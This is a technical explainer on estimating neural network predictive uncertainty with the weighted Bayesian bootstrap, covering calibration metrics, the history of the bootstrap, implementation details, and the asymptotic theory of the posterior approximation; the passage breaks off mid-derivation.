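# Neural network uncertainty from randomly weighted training: how it works and how well it is calibrated

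## Predictive uncertainty, calibration and the bootstrap: the background

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that keep the network's errors small on a set of examples, and each run returns one set of values. Given an image of a handwritten digit, the trained network may assign a probability of 0.97 to "seven". Another network, trained just as sensibly, might assign 0.60 because it had different training examples or a different seed, which determines the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. A user cannot tell from the 0.97 alone how much it depends on these chance differences.

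Randomly weighted training reveals such differences by training the network many times. Before each run, the analyst draws a random positive number for every training example and multiplies that example's loss (its share of the total error) by that number. Each run produces a slightly different network, called a draw, and the analyst uses the spread of the draws' predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The best-known version is the weighted Bayesian bootstrap (WBB), which needs only ordinary training software.

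The word "weights" is ambiguous here because engineers use it for the numbers inside a network and statisticians use it for multipliers on the data. Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2025) use it both ways in *Generative Bayesian Hyperparameter Tuning*. It is safer to call the numbers that training adjusts "parameters" and the random multipliers that the analyst fixes before a run "observation weights". The "random weight neural networks" in *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva, 2026) are a different subject. Their hidden layers hold random parameters that never change, and the analyst estimates only the output coefficients.

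### Posterior and predictive distribution

Bayesian statistics has a ready account of what a spread of fitted networks might mean. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed outcomes. Rescaled so that it totals one, the product is the posterior. Ordinary training already contains most of this in disguise, since it usually minimises

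$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\phi(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, $\phi$ for a penalty on large parameters and $\lambda$ for the penalty's strength. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, then $\exp\{-L(\theta)\}$ is proportional to the likelihood times $\exp\{-\lambda\phi(\theta)\}$, as Newton, Polson and Xu (2021), in *Weighted Bayesian bootstrap for scalable posterior distributions*, set out. The penalty is therefore a prior, and a perfectly trained network sits at the peak of the posterior. A squared penalty corresponds to a normal prior. In the digit-recognition network of Newton and colleagues $\lambda$ was 0.0001, which by this formula means a normal prior with a standard deviation of about 71 on each penalised parameter. That is close to having no prior opinion.

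Knowing the peak does not help with the width. For a new input $x$ the Bayesian answer is the predictive distribution, which averages over the whole posterior given the data $D$:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\theta^{(m)}).$$

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes the integral as the average output of an infinite ensemble of networks, weighted by posterior probability. The sum on the right approximates this average with $M$ draws. If three draws give "seven" probabilities of 0.97, 0.60 and 0.83, the predictive probability is their average, 0.80.

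This distribution combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the fitted function, which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in the outcome that would remain even if the function were known. For a numerical outcome, the two variances add. Suppose three draws predict tomorrow's temperature as 18, 20 and 22 degrees, each with an estimated standard deviation of 3 for the day-to-day noise. The predictions have a variance of 2.7 and the noise a variance of 9, so the total variance is 11.7 and the standard deviation is 3.4. The spread between draws alone would give a standard deviation of only 1.6. *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks* (2026) adds the two variances in a network trained on supernova data, taking the epistemic term from repeated randomised predictions and the aleatoric term from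 a noise variance that the network learns.

Averaging over a posterior does not guarantee calibrated probabilities, so Bayesian predictions still need to be checked against outcomes. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which concerns networks that infer a simulator's settings from its output, shows that an average over networks with a normal prior on the parameters need not be calibrated even before any data come in. It argues that a small amount of data cannot be expected to fix this.

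### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecasting method calibrated if events it gives probability $p$ occur with relative frequency $p$. Researchers studying classifiers usually check a narrower condition, that the network's confidence in its chosen answer matches the chance that the answer is correct. *WATS* (2025), a paper on correcting the confidence of networks for graph data, uses this narrower sense.

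Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the mismatch into one number. The analyst sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $b$, and averages the gaps according to the number of predictions $n_b$ in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

An ECE quoted without its binning is hard to interpret, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. For example, suppose a network makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.90, of which 48 are correct, and 40 with confidence 0.60, of which 30 are correct. The accuracies of the two groups are 0.80 and 0.75. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. The same 100 predictions in a single bin have a mean confidence and an accuracy of 0.78, so the ECE is zero.

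For numerical predictions, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. If 164 of 200 intervals labelled 90% contain the truth, their coverage is 0.82. The standard error for 200 independent intervals is about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 0.08. With only 20 intervals the standard error is 0.07, and 16 hits would be weak evidence of miscalibration. Intervals labelled 90% that always contain the truth are also miscalibrated, because they are too wide.

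Intervals built only from the spread between draws are meant to cover the underlying function, not the next noisy outcome. An experimenter can test them directly only when the function is known, which in practice means using synthetic data. *Ribbon* (2026) reports such a test on a noisy sine curve. Intervals from ensembles of separately trained networks and from local Gaussian approximations to the posterior both contained the true function less often than their nominal level, especially outside the range of the training inputs.

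A forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. One forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day. Another announces 90% on 50 of the days, of which 45 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a listener decide when to take an umbrella. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, make the same point for continuous outcomes with a "climatological" forecaster who issues the long-run distribution whatever the current conditions. Over 10,000 simulated forecasts, the standard calibration histogram for this forecaster was essentially as flat as the one for an ideal forecaster who knew the conditions each time. They propose looking for the sharpest predictive distributions, meaning the most concentrated, among those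 that are calibrated.

Proper scoring rules combine both demands in a single penalty. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain, a rule is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating what she believes. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is $(p-y)^2$, with $y$ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is $-\log p(y)$, better known in machine learning as the negative log-likelihood. Both separate the rain forecasters at once, where ECE sees no difference:

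| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

For numerical outcomes there is the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than $x$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. In the simulation of Gneiting and colleagues the climatological forecaster has an expected CRPS of about 0.80 and the ideal forecaster one of 0.56.

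These scores weight errors differently. A network that gives probability 0.0001 to the outcome that occurs incurs a negative log-likelihood of 9.2, while the Brier penalty for a yes-or-no event never exceeds 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A good score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a lower negative log-likelihood is not by itself evidence of better calibration.

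### The bootstrap and Rubin's version of it

Measuring uncertainty by refitting is much older than deep learning. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, estimates how much an estimate would vary if the data were collected again. The method treats the $n$ observations as if they were the whole population, draws $n$ of them at random with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats. The distribution of the results approximates the estimate's sampling distribution. Each resample in effect weights every observation by the number of times it was drawn, and in a large dataset about 37% of the observations get a weight of zero.

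*The Bayesian Bootstrap* (Rubin, 1981) leaves the data unchanged and makes the weights continuous. The weights follow a Dirichlet distribution under which every set of $n$ non-negative fractions summing to one is equally likely. *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (Hjort, 1991) describes one way to generate them, which is to draw $n$ exponential random numbers with mean 1 and divide each by their sum. *A Bayesian bootstrap for censored data* (1993) describes another, which is to draw $n-1$ uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and use the $n$ resulting gaps as the weights.

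The observations 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 have a mean of 6. Efron's bootstrap might draw them 2, 0, 1, 1 and 1 times, which gives a mean of 5.8. Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap keeps every observation and weights them randomly. It might draw the exponential numbers 0.2, 1.5, 0.7, 2.1 and 0.5, then divide each by their sum to get the weights 0.04, 0.30, 0.14, 0.42 and 0.10, which give a weighted mean of 6.1.

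Rubin's bootstrap uses nearly the same arithmetic as Efron's but interprets the results differently. Rubin treats the collection of reweighted results as a posterior distribution for the unknown quantity, whereas Efron uses resamples to estimate how a statistic varies from sample to sample. Hjort showed that the distinction matters little for smooth quantities and large samples, where five approaches agree to first order, including Efron's bootstrap, Rubin's, and a full Bayesian analysis with a prior over all possible distributions. He concluded that reading a bootstrap histogram as a posterior "isn't so incorrect after all". The approaches agree on centre and spread but not on shape, since the exact posterior has about twice the skewness of its bootstrap approximation, though both skewnesses are small in samples of moderate size. Kaplan and Hofmann (2023), in *High-order Coverage of Smoothed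 Bayesian Bootstrap Intervals for Population Quantiles*, find that for quantiles the coverage error of Rubin's intervals shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, no faster than with the ordinary bootstrap, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times the data.

Rubin warned that both methods rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and that their conclusions are generally sensitive to them. One such assumption, which *Beyond Objective Priors for the Bayesian Bootstrap Analysis of Survey Data* takes from his paper, is that every possible value has already appeared in the sample. This assumption routinely fails when neural networks are in use. Reweighting the training set cannot add examples from a region of inputs it lacks, so any spread among the draws in that region comes from how the networks happen to extrapolate.

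### From reweighted likelihoods to reweighted networks

Newton (1991), in the doctoral thesis *The weighted likelihood bootstrap and an algorithm for prepivoting*, extended Rubin's idea to models with parameters. Newton and Raftery (1994), in *Approximate Bayesian-Inference with the Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap*, brought it to a wide statistical audience. Each draw maximises a reweighted log-likelihood, $\sum_i w_i\log f(x_i\mid\theta)$, where $f$ is the model's probability for an observation and the weights $w_i$ are independent exponential random numbers. Anyone with software for maximum likelihood could produce approximate posterior draws this way, without Markov chain Monte Carlo, which was then a new technique for exploring a posterior by a long random walk. The draws were correct to first order. Resampling them to favour those with more probability under the posterior than under the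 bootstrap could correct much of the remaining error.

Objections appeared in the discussion printed with the paper. Gelman (1994), in *Discussion of the Paper by Newton and Raftery*, accepted the method where its draws lie fairly close to the target posterior, but called it tricky to tell whether they are close enough. Grieve, another discussant, objected more fundamentally that the method simulates the mean from the same distribution whichever model the analyst assumes from a broad standard family. For example, if ten observations from a normal distribution with known variance 1 have a sample variance of 0.5, the posterior for the mean under a flat prior has a standard deviation of 0.32, but the reweighted draws have one of 0.20. The draws are about a third too narrow if the model is right, but the spread taken from the data may be the better guide if the assumed variance is wrong, so how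 serious the objection is depends on how far the analyst trusts the model.

Interest in the method revived around 2020. *Introducing prior information in Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap with applications to model misspecification* (2021) attributes this partly to parallel computing, which suits the method because each draw is a separate optimisation. Newton and colleagues then created the WBB by extending the method to penalised objectives, giving the penalty its own random weight, and running the optimisation in the same software that trains neural networks. They conjecture that the WBB approximates the posterior, and support this with a large-sample argument for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. They acknowledge that its relation to the posterior under any specific prior is generally unknown. *Random-weighting in LASSO regression* (Ng and Newton, 2021) works out the theory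 for linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, and finds that the draws have both an approximate Bayesian interpretation and a sampling-theory one.

The 2021 paper by Newton and colleagues includes one neural network, which classified handwritten digits. Its test accuracy centred on about 0.75 across draws, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.89, so refitting clearly had a large effect. The paper shows these accuracies in a histogram, but it does not test calibration by comparing the network's averaged probabilities with the frequency of correct answers.

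In 2025 Lopes and colleagues proposed training a second network to produce the parameters for any choice of observation weights, which would spare the user most of the retraining. They say the WBB serves a similar purpose to Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at prediction time, and deep Gaussian processes, which stack layers of random functions. They report results on tuning speed and predictive accuracy, but none on calibration or coverage.

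That leaves open whether the spread of such runs can be read as a probability. If 90 of 100 draws put a patient's risk below 5%, can a doctor be 90% sure that it is? One justification would be theoretical, that the draws approximate a posterior someone is willing to defend. Another would be empirical, that probabilities computed this way have matched observed frequencies on new cases. Neither guarantees the other, since a posterior from a poor prior can be badly calibrated, and draws that match no recognisable posterior may still give well-calibrated probabilities.

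## From randomly weighted training runs to a predictive distribution

The WBB changes one thing in ordinary training, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. In each run this becomes

$$L_w(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,w_0\,\phi(\theta),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the observation weights and $w_0$ multiplies the penalty. In the version that Newton and colleagues define, all $n+1$ weights are independent exponential random numbers with mean 1. Setting every weight to 1 recovers ordinary training. The algorithm has four steps:

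1. Choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ once, for example by cross-validation with the unweighted loss, and keep it for all runs.
2. For each training example, and once for the penalty, draw a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and set $w=\log(1/u)$.
3. Minimise $L_w$ with the usual optimiser and store the resulting parameters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh random numbers until there are $M$ draws.

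The formula in step 2 gives exponentially distributed weights because $\log(1/u)$ exceeds $t$ exactly when $u$ is below $e^{-t}$, which happens with probability $e^{-t}$. For example, a $u$ of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.69, and a $u$ of 0.05 gives 3.0. Multiplying all $n+1$ weights by the same constant doesn't change the minimiser, so only their ratios matter.

With $M$ machines in parallel, the runs take about as long as one training, but a single machine must do all $M$ trainings in sequence. In a regression simulation that ran the draws one after another, Newton and colleagues found that the WBB took about 1.5 times as long as a Markov chain sampler for the corresponding Bayesian model.

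### An example by hand

Take three observations, 2, 4 and 9, with one parameter $\theta$, squared loss and no penalty. Minimising $\sum_i w_i(x_i-\theta)^2$ means solving $\sum_i w_i(x_i-\theta)=0$, so each run returns a weighted mean. Three runs might go as follows:

| Run | Uniform numbers | Observation weights | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61, 0.20, 0.85 | 0.49, 1.61, 0.16 | 3.92 |
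| 2 | 0.74, 0.90, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.11, 1.90 | 7.86 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.52, 0.47 | 1.11, 0.65, 0.76 | 4.62 |

In this case there is an exact formula for the spread that endless runs would show. Divided by their sum, the weights follow Rubin's Dirichlet distribution, under which each has variance $(n-1)/\{n^2(n+1)\}$ and each pair has covariance $-1/\{n^2(n+1)\}$. Adding up the terms gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i\Bigr)=\frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2=\frac{26/3}{4}\approx 2.17,$$

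and a standard deviation of about 1.47. Efron's bootstrap has $n$ in place of $n+1$ and gives 1.70. The textbook standard error, which also corrects for estimating the variance from the same data, is 2.08. The WBB figure is therefore 29% below the textbook one with three observations, but only 1% below it with a hundred. No weighted mean can fall outside the range from 2 to 9, however many runs there are.

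### Observation weights in minibatch training

For a network there is no formula for the minimiser. The optimiser takes many small steps, each based on a minibatch $E$ of $b$ examples, and multiplies each example's gradient by its weight:

$$g=\frac{n}{b}\sum_{i\in E}w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,w_0\nabla\phi(\theta).$$

The factor $n/b$ scales the minibatch up to the whole dataset, so that $g$ equals the gradient of $L_w$ on average. The appendix of Newton and colleagues also puts $n/b$ in front of the penalty's gradient. This looks like a mistake, because every step already includes the full penalty, and the extra factor would multiply its strength by $n/b$. Training software usually averages the losses in a minibatch, so the matching penalty is $(\lambda/n)\,w_0\,\phi(\theta)$, and a user who forgets to divide by $n$ imposes a prior far stronger than intended. Lopes and colleagues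 write their objective in the averaged form, so the same value of $\lambda$ gives a different penalty strength in their paper than in the 2021 paper.

Each example has to keep the same weight for the whole run. If the analyst redraws the weights at every step, they average out to 1, and every run moves toward the unweighted minimum with some extra noise. Dividing by the sum of the weights in the minibatch instead of by $b$ causes a subtler error, because an example then counts for more when the other examples in its minibatch have small weights.

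Large weights can also destabilise training. The largest of $n$ exponential weights averages about $\log n+0.58$, which is 6.8 for 500 examples and 11.6 for 60,000. A step size that suits unweighted training may be too large for a minibatch containing such an example. If the run goes wrong as a result, it adds spread to the draws that doesn't reflect uncertainty in the data.

### Which weights to draw

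Efron's whole-number weights, which follow a multinomial distribution, are one alternative to exponential weights. *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap* (Gotwalt, Xu and colleagues, 2018) compares the two schemes. When both are scaled to have mean 1, the multinomial weights have variance $(n-1)/n$ and the exponential weights, now called Dirichlet weights, have variance $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is practically the same in any large dataset. However, a multinomial resample gives about 37% of examples a weight of zero, whereas Dirichlet weights are always positive, though about 5% of them are below 0.05.

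Leaving out examples does harm when a few observations carry most of the information. Gotwalt and colleagues analyse records of 1,703 aircraft engines, of which only six had failed. A resample leaves out all six with probability 0.25%, so among 2,500 resamples about six would contain no failures and give no estimate of the failure distribution. The same problem affects a classifier with a rare class: if the training set has two examples of a disease, 13.5% of resamples contain neither. With positive weights, every example contributes to every run. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) also notes that if no linear rule perfectly separates yes-or-no outcomes in the full sample, none does under positive weights. Perfect separation would drive the coefficients of a logistic regression to infinity.

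Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two schemes in real networks. They divided the epistemic uncertainty from reweighting the data by the epistemic uncertainty from the seed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, the ratio was 0.24 with multinomial weights and 0.11 with Dirichlet weights. On a set of news articles, it was 0.47 and 0.37. On 900 images of skin lesions, the order reversed, with 0.61 for multinomial weights and 0.66 for Dirichlet. On the two larger datasets, leaving examples out changed a network more than reducing their weight. Switching schemes is therefore likely to change the spread, even though the weights have nearly the same variance.

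For smooth estimators in large samples, the draws have about $r$ times the standard deviation that Efron's bootstrap would give, where $r$ is the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. Exponential weights have $r=1$. So do weights from a Beta(1/2, 3/2) distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are both 0.25. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* shows that these Beta weights give more accurate coverage for one kind of interval. Dirichlet weights with concentration $\alpha$ have $r\approx1/\sqrt\alpha$, so $\alpha=4$ halves the spread and $\alpha=0.25$ doubles it. *Ribbon* tunes $\alpha$ on validation data, so the width of its intervals comes partly from that tuning rather than from the bootstrap argument alone.

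With $\alpha=1$, the weights vary as much in relative terms in large samples as in small ones. For 10,000 examples, each weight averages 0.0001 with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Le and Park (2026), who study random forests (averages of many decision trees) in *Improving the Predictive Performance of Bootstrap Aggregating by Dirichlet Resampling*, argue instead that in large samples these weights are almost indistinguishable from no reweighting at all. That would undermine the WBB if it were right. Their proof bounds the distance between the vector of weights and the vector with $1/n$ in every place. This distance is only about 0.01 for 10,000 examples, but it is small because the weights themselves are small.

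Their experiments give the claim little support either. On the Adult income data, a forest with Efron's bootstrap has a negative log-likelihood of 0.357, against 0.489 for the same forest without resampling. Efron's weights vary about as much as those for $\alpha=1$, though the zeros among them may explain part of the gap. Their search also stopped at an $\alpha$ of about $10{,}000/n$, so it did not reach $\alpha=1$ on training sets of more than 10,000 examples.

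### Weights on the penalty

The penalty weight $w_0$ can be a single random number, a separate one for every parameter, or fixed at 1. A single random weight makes the strength of the prior vary widely between runs. In one run in twenty $w_0$ is above 3.0, and in another one in twenty it is below 0.05, a ratio of nearly 60. With the penalty $\theta^2$ and $\lambda=1$, each estimate in the hand-worked example becomes $\sum_i w_ix_i/(\sum_i w_i+w_0)$. The first run, which gave 3.92 without a penalty, gives 3.84 if $w_0$ is 0.05 and 1.69 if it is 3.0.

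When there are many parameters and the penalty is a sum of one term for each, Newton and colleagues recommend weighting each term separately, partly to soften the effect of an occasional large common weight. The overall strength of the penalty then varies little between runs, but the pull on each parameter still varies. Fixing the penalty weight removes this variation altogether. In data on 442 diabetes patients, *Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap for Scalable Bayes* (Newton, Polson and Xu, 2018) found the coefficients more concentrated with a fixed penalty weight than with a random one.

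Large-sample theory gives little reason to prefer any of the three schemes. Ng and Newton prove consistency and approximate normality for all of them in penalised linear regression with a fixed number of coefficients. The choice matters most when the prior is strong relative to the data, so it should make little difference with a prior as weak as the one in the digit-recognition network.

### From draws to predictions

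Each stored draw makes a prediction for a new input, and the predictive distribution averages the predicted probabilities over the random weights. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) writes this average as $\mathbb E_w[p(y\mid x,D,w)]$. Averaging the networks' parameters instead would be unreliable, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and a network with their averaged parameters may compute a different, useless function.

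Lopes and colleagues suggest using the variance and quantiles of the draws as well as their average. If the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the probability of "seven" are 0.55 and 0.98, that probability varies widely across draws. The interval describes the probability, so it cannot contain or miss the digit itself.

For a numerical outcome, let draw $m$ predict a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. The variance of the predictive distribution splits into

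$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

To obtain quantiles, the analyst simulates outcomes from each draw by adding noise with variance $\sigma_m^2$ to $\mu_m$, then pools them. Newton and colleagues fit a smooth curve to 500 simulated points with a noise standard deviation of 2 and plot a band of two bootstrap standard deviations on either side. The band omits the noise, so an interval for a new point would also need to include the noise variance of 4. If the network does not learn the noise variance, the analyst has to estimate it from data outside the training set, because a network that fits its training examples exactly leaves no residuals on them.

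Class probabilities call for another measure, because the noise is already inside them. The usual one compares entropies. The entropy $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ of a set of class probabilities is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all are equally likely. With $p^{(m)}$ for the class probabilities of draw $m$ and $\bar p$ for their average,

$$\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

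$I$ estimates the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which is how much knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose every draw gives an image a 50% chance of showing a seven. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the draws are both 0.69, so $I$ is zero. If half the draws instead give 95% and the other half 5%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the average entropy is only 0.20 and $I$ is 0.49. More training data might resolve the uncertainty in the second case, but it would not help in the first, where the image itself is ambiguous.

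Jain and Bates estimate $I$ from networks trained with Dirichlet weights and prove that the estimate approaches the Bayesian value in large samples, provided that the model is correct and its parameters are identifiable, conditions they concede are doubtful for deep networks. Their expansion also shows how $I$ relates to the variance of the draws. For two classes it is approximately

$$I\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

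The same disagreement between draws therefore gives a larger $I$ when the probability is near 0 or 1. A standard deviation of 0.02 gives an $I$ of 0.0008 around a probability of 0.5 and about 0.010 around 0.02, thirteen times as much. So ranking inputs by $I$ can give a different order from ranking them by variance.

### How many draws

Each draw requires a training run, so $M$ is often small, which adds sampling error to the summaries. For roughly normal draws, the relative error of their standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2(M-1)}$, which is 24% for 10 draws, 14% for 25, 7% for 100 and 5% for about 200. The average needs fewer draws. If the draws of a probability have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.04. Having few draws also biases mutual information downward, by a factor of roughly $(M-1)/M$ when the draws differ little, which makes it about 20%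 too low with five draws.

Estimating extreme quantiles takes the most runs. A further draw is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places when all the draws are ranked, and it falls outside the range of the first $M$ only if it ranks lowest or highest. The range therefore covers it with probability $(M-1)/(M+1)$, which is 82% for 10 runs and reaches 95% at 39. This result holds for any shape of distribution, but it applies only to another draw from the same procedure and guarantees nothing about the true value.

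Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, found a way to build intervals from far fewer refits by using the original, unweighted fit as well. Let $\hat\psi$ be the original estimate and $\psi^{*}_1,\dots,\psi^{*}_B$ the estimates from $B$ refits. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\psi\pm t_{B,\,0.975}\,S,\qquad S^2=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\psi^{*}_b-\hat\psi)^2,$$

where $t_{B,\,0.975}$ is the 97.5% point of Student's $t$ distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom. The argument starts from the usual condition for the bootstrap to work, that in large samples the refits scatter around the original estimate as the original estimate scatters around the truth. All these deviations are then independent normal variables with the same unknown standard deviation. Dividing $\hat\psi-\psi$ by $S$ cancels it, and what remains follows a $t$ distribution even when $B$ is 1. If a model predicts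 20 and four refits predict 18, 21, 19 and 23, $S$ is 1.94, the multiplier is 2.78 and the interval is 20 ± 5.4. The normal multiplier of 1.96 would have given ± 3.8, which ignores how poorly four refits determine a standard deviation.

Lam tested the method on a quantile of an exponential distribution, with 100 observations and 1,000 repetitions. The percentile bootstrap uses quantiles of the refits as the interval's endpoints.

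| Refits | Coverage, cheap bootstrap | Mean width | Coverage, percentile bootstrap | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 2.42 | not defined | not defined |
| 2 | 93% | 0.95 | 32% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.63 | 69% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.53 | 80% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.50 | 92% | 0.44 |

Using fewer refits makes the intervals wider. Compared with unlimited refitting, the average interval is about five times as wide with one refit, 25% wider with five and 11% wider with ten. Five to ten refits therefore look like a sensible minimum.

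*Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) extends the coverage guarantee to problems in which the number of parameters grows nearly as fast as the number of examples, but many neural networks have far more parameters than examples. The random seed also adds noise to training. Lam shows that when the computation is noisy, the original estimate and the deviations of the refits are no longer independent, and the interval needs a different form. There is no proof that the simple formula's coverage guarantee holds for single training runs with different seeds.

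### The digit-recognition demonstration

The 2021 paper by Newton and colleagues tested a neural network on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The caption of the results gives $n=500$, which in the paper's notation means 500 training examples. The network had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and 109,386 parameters. The paper does not report the number of draws. The test accuracies were centred near 0.75, with a long tail towards low values. Their 95% interval ran from 0.407 to 0.893, and 99% of them exceeded 0.35.

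Sampling error in the test set is too small to explain this spread, since 10,000 images give a standard error of at most 0.005. Newton and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the simple architecture, but Lopes and colleagues report 97.1% on MNIST for an ordinary network of the same general type. The small training set is a more likely cause of the typical value. For the worst draws, an optimiser failure seems plausible, because exponential weights leave an effective sample size of about $n/2$, here 250 examples, and halving the data would not normally lower accuracy from 0.75 to 0.41. Control runs with all weights at 1 and only the seed changing would have shown how much of the spread the weights caused.

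A spread of accuracies cannot show whether the predictions are calibrated, because accuracy doesn't measure confidence. For example, 100 draws could each be right on 75% of the images and always 99% confident. If they all make the same mistakes, the averaged prediction is 99% confident but only 75% accurate, so it is badly overconfident. If each draw instead errs on different images and picks its wrong digits at random, the average gives the right digit a probability of about 0.74 on nearly every image. Its top choice is then almost always correct, so it is badly underconfident. Both cases have the same histogram of accuracies, a single spike at 0.75, and an ECE of about 0.25, but the calibration errors are in opposite directions.

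Each draw has its own accuracy, which the test set measures almost exactly, so the interval from 0.407 to 0.893 has no single true value to cover.

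## Which posterior the randomly weighted runs approximate

The draws scatter around the unweighted fit. In a large sample, a short calculation gives the size and shape of that scatter, which can be compared with the width of the Bayesian posterior. *Ribbon*, which replaces reweighted refitting with an approximation that takes less compute, gives the full calculation.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the unweighted optimum and $g_i=\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ the gradient of example $i$'s loss at that point. The result depends on two matrices:

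$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta),\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

$H$ is the average curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the optimum. $G$ measures how large the individual examples' gradients $g_i$ are. At the optimum the $g_i$ sum to zero, but $G$ is zero only if every $g_i$ is zero.

Let $v_i$ be the observation weights divided by their sum. The draw $\theta_w$ solves $\sum_i v_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta_w)=0$. Expanding each gradient around $\hat\theta$, and replacing the weighted average of the curvatures by $H$, gives

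$$0\approx\sum_i v_i g_i+H(\theta_w-\hat\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_w-\hat\theta\approx-H^{-1}\sum_i\Bigl(v_i-\frac1n\Bigr)g_i.$$

Subtracting $1/n$ changes nothing, because the $g_i$ sum to zero. Each example therefore moves the fit in its own direction, in proportion to how far its weight exceeds the average. For Dirichlet weights with concentration $\alpha$, the variances and covariances of the $v_i$ are those given earlier for Rubin's weights, with $n\alpha+1$ in place of $n+1$. Adding up the terms gives

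$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_w)\approx\frac{1}{n\alpha+1}\,H^{-1}GH^{-1}.$$

For the observations 2, 4 and 9, the squared losses at the mean of 5 have gradients 6, 2 and −8 and curvature 2, so $G$ is 34.67. The formula then gives $34.67/(4\times4)=2.17$, the variance found earlier. The match is exact because every observation has the same curvature. In general, *Ribbon* proves that the approximation has an error of order $1/n$ in each draw, while the draws spread over a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$. With a hundred times as much data, the error shrinks by a factor of 100 and the spread by a factor of 10.

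Near its peak the log posterior is roughly $-\tfrac n2(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}H(\theta-\hat\theta)$, which is the exponent of a normal distribution with covariance $H^{-1}/n$. The draws match it if $G$ equals $H$. That happens in large samples when the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model. A probability density $p$ integrates to 1 whatever its parameters, so differentiating the integral twice must give zero, and rearranging the result yields

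$$\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla^2\ell\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top}\bigr]\qquad\text{for }\ell=-\log p$$

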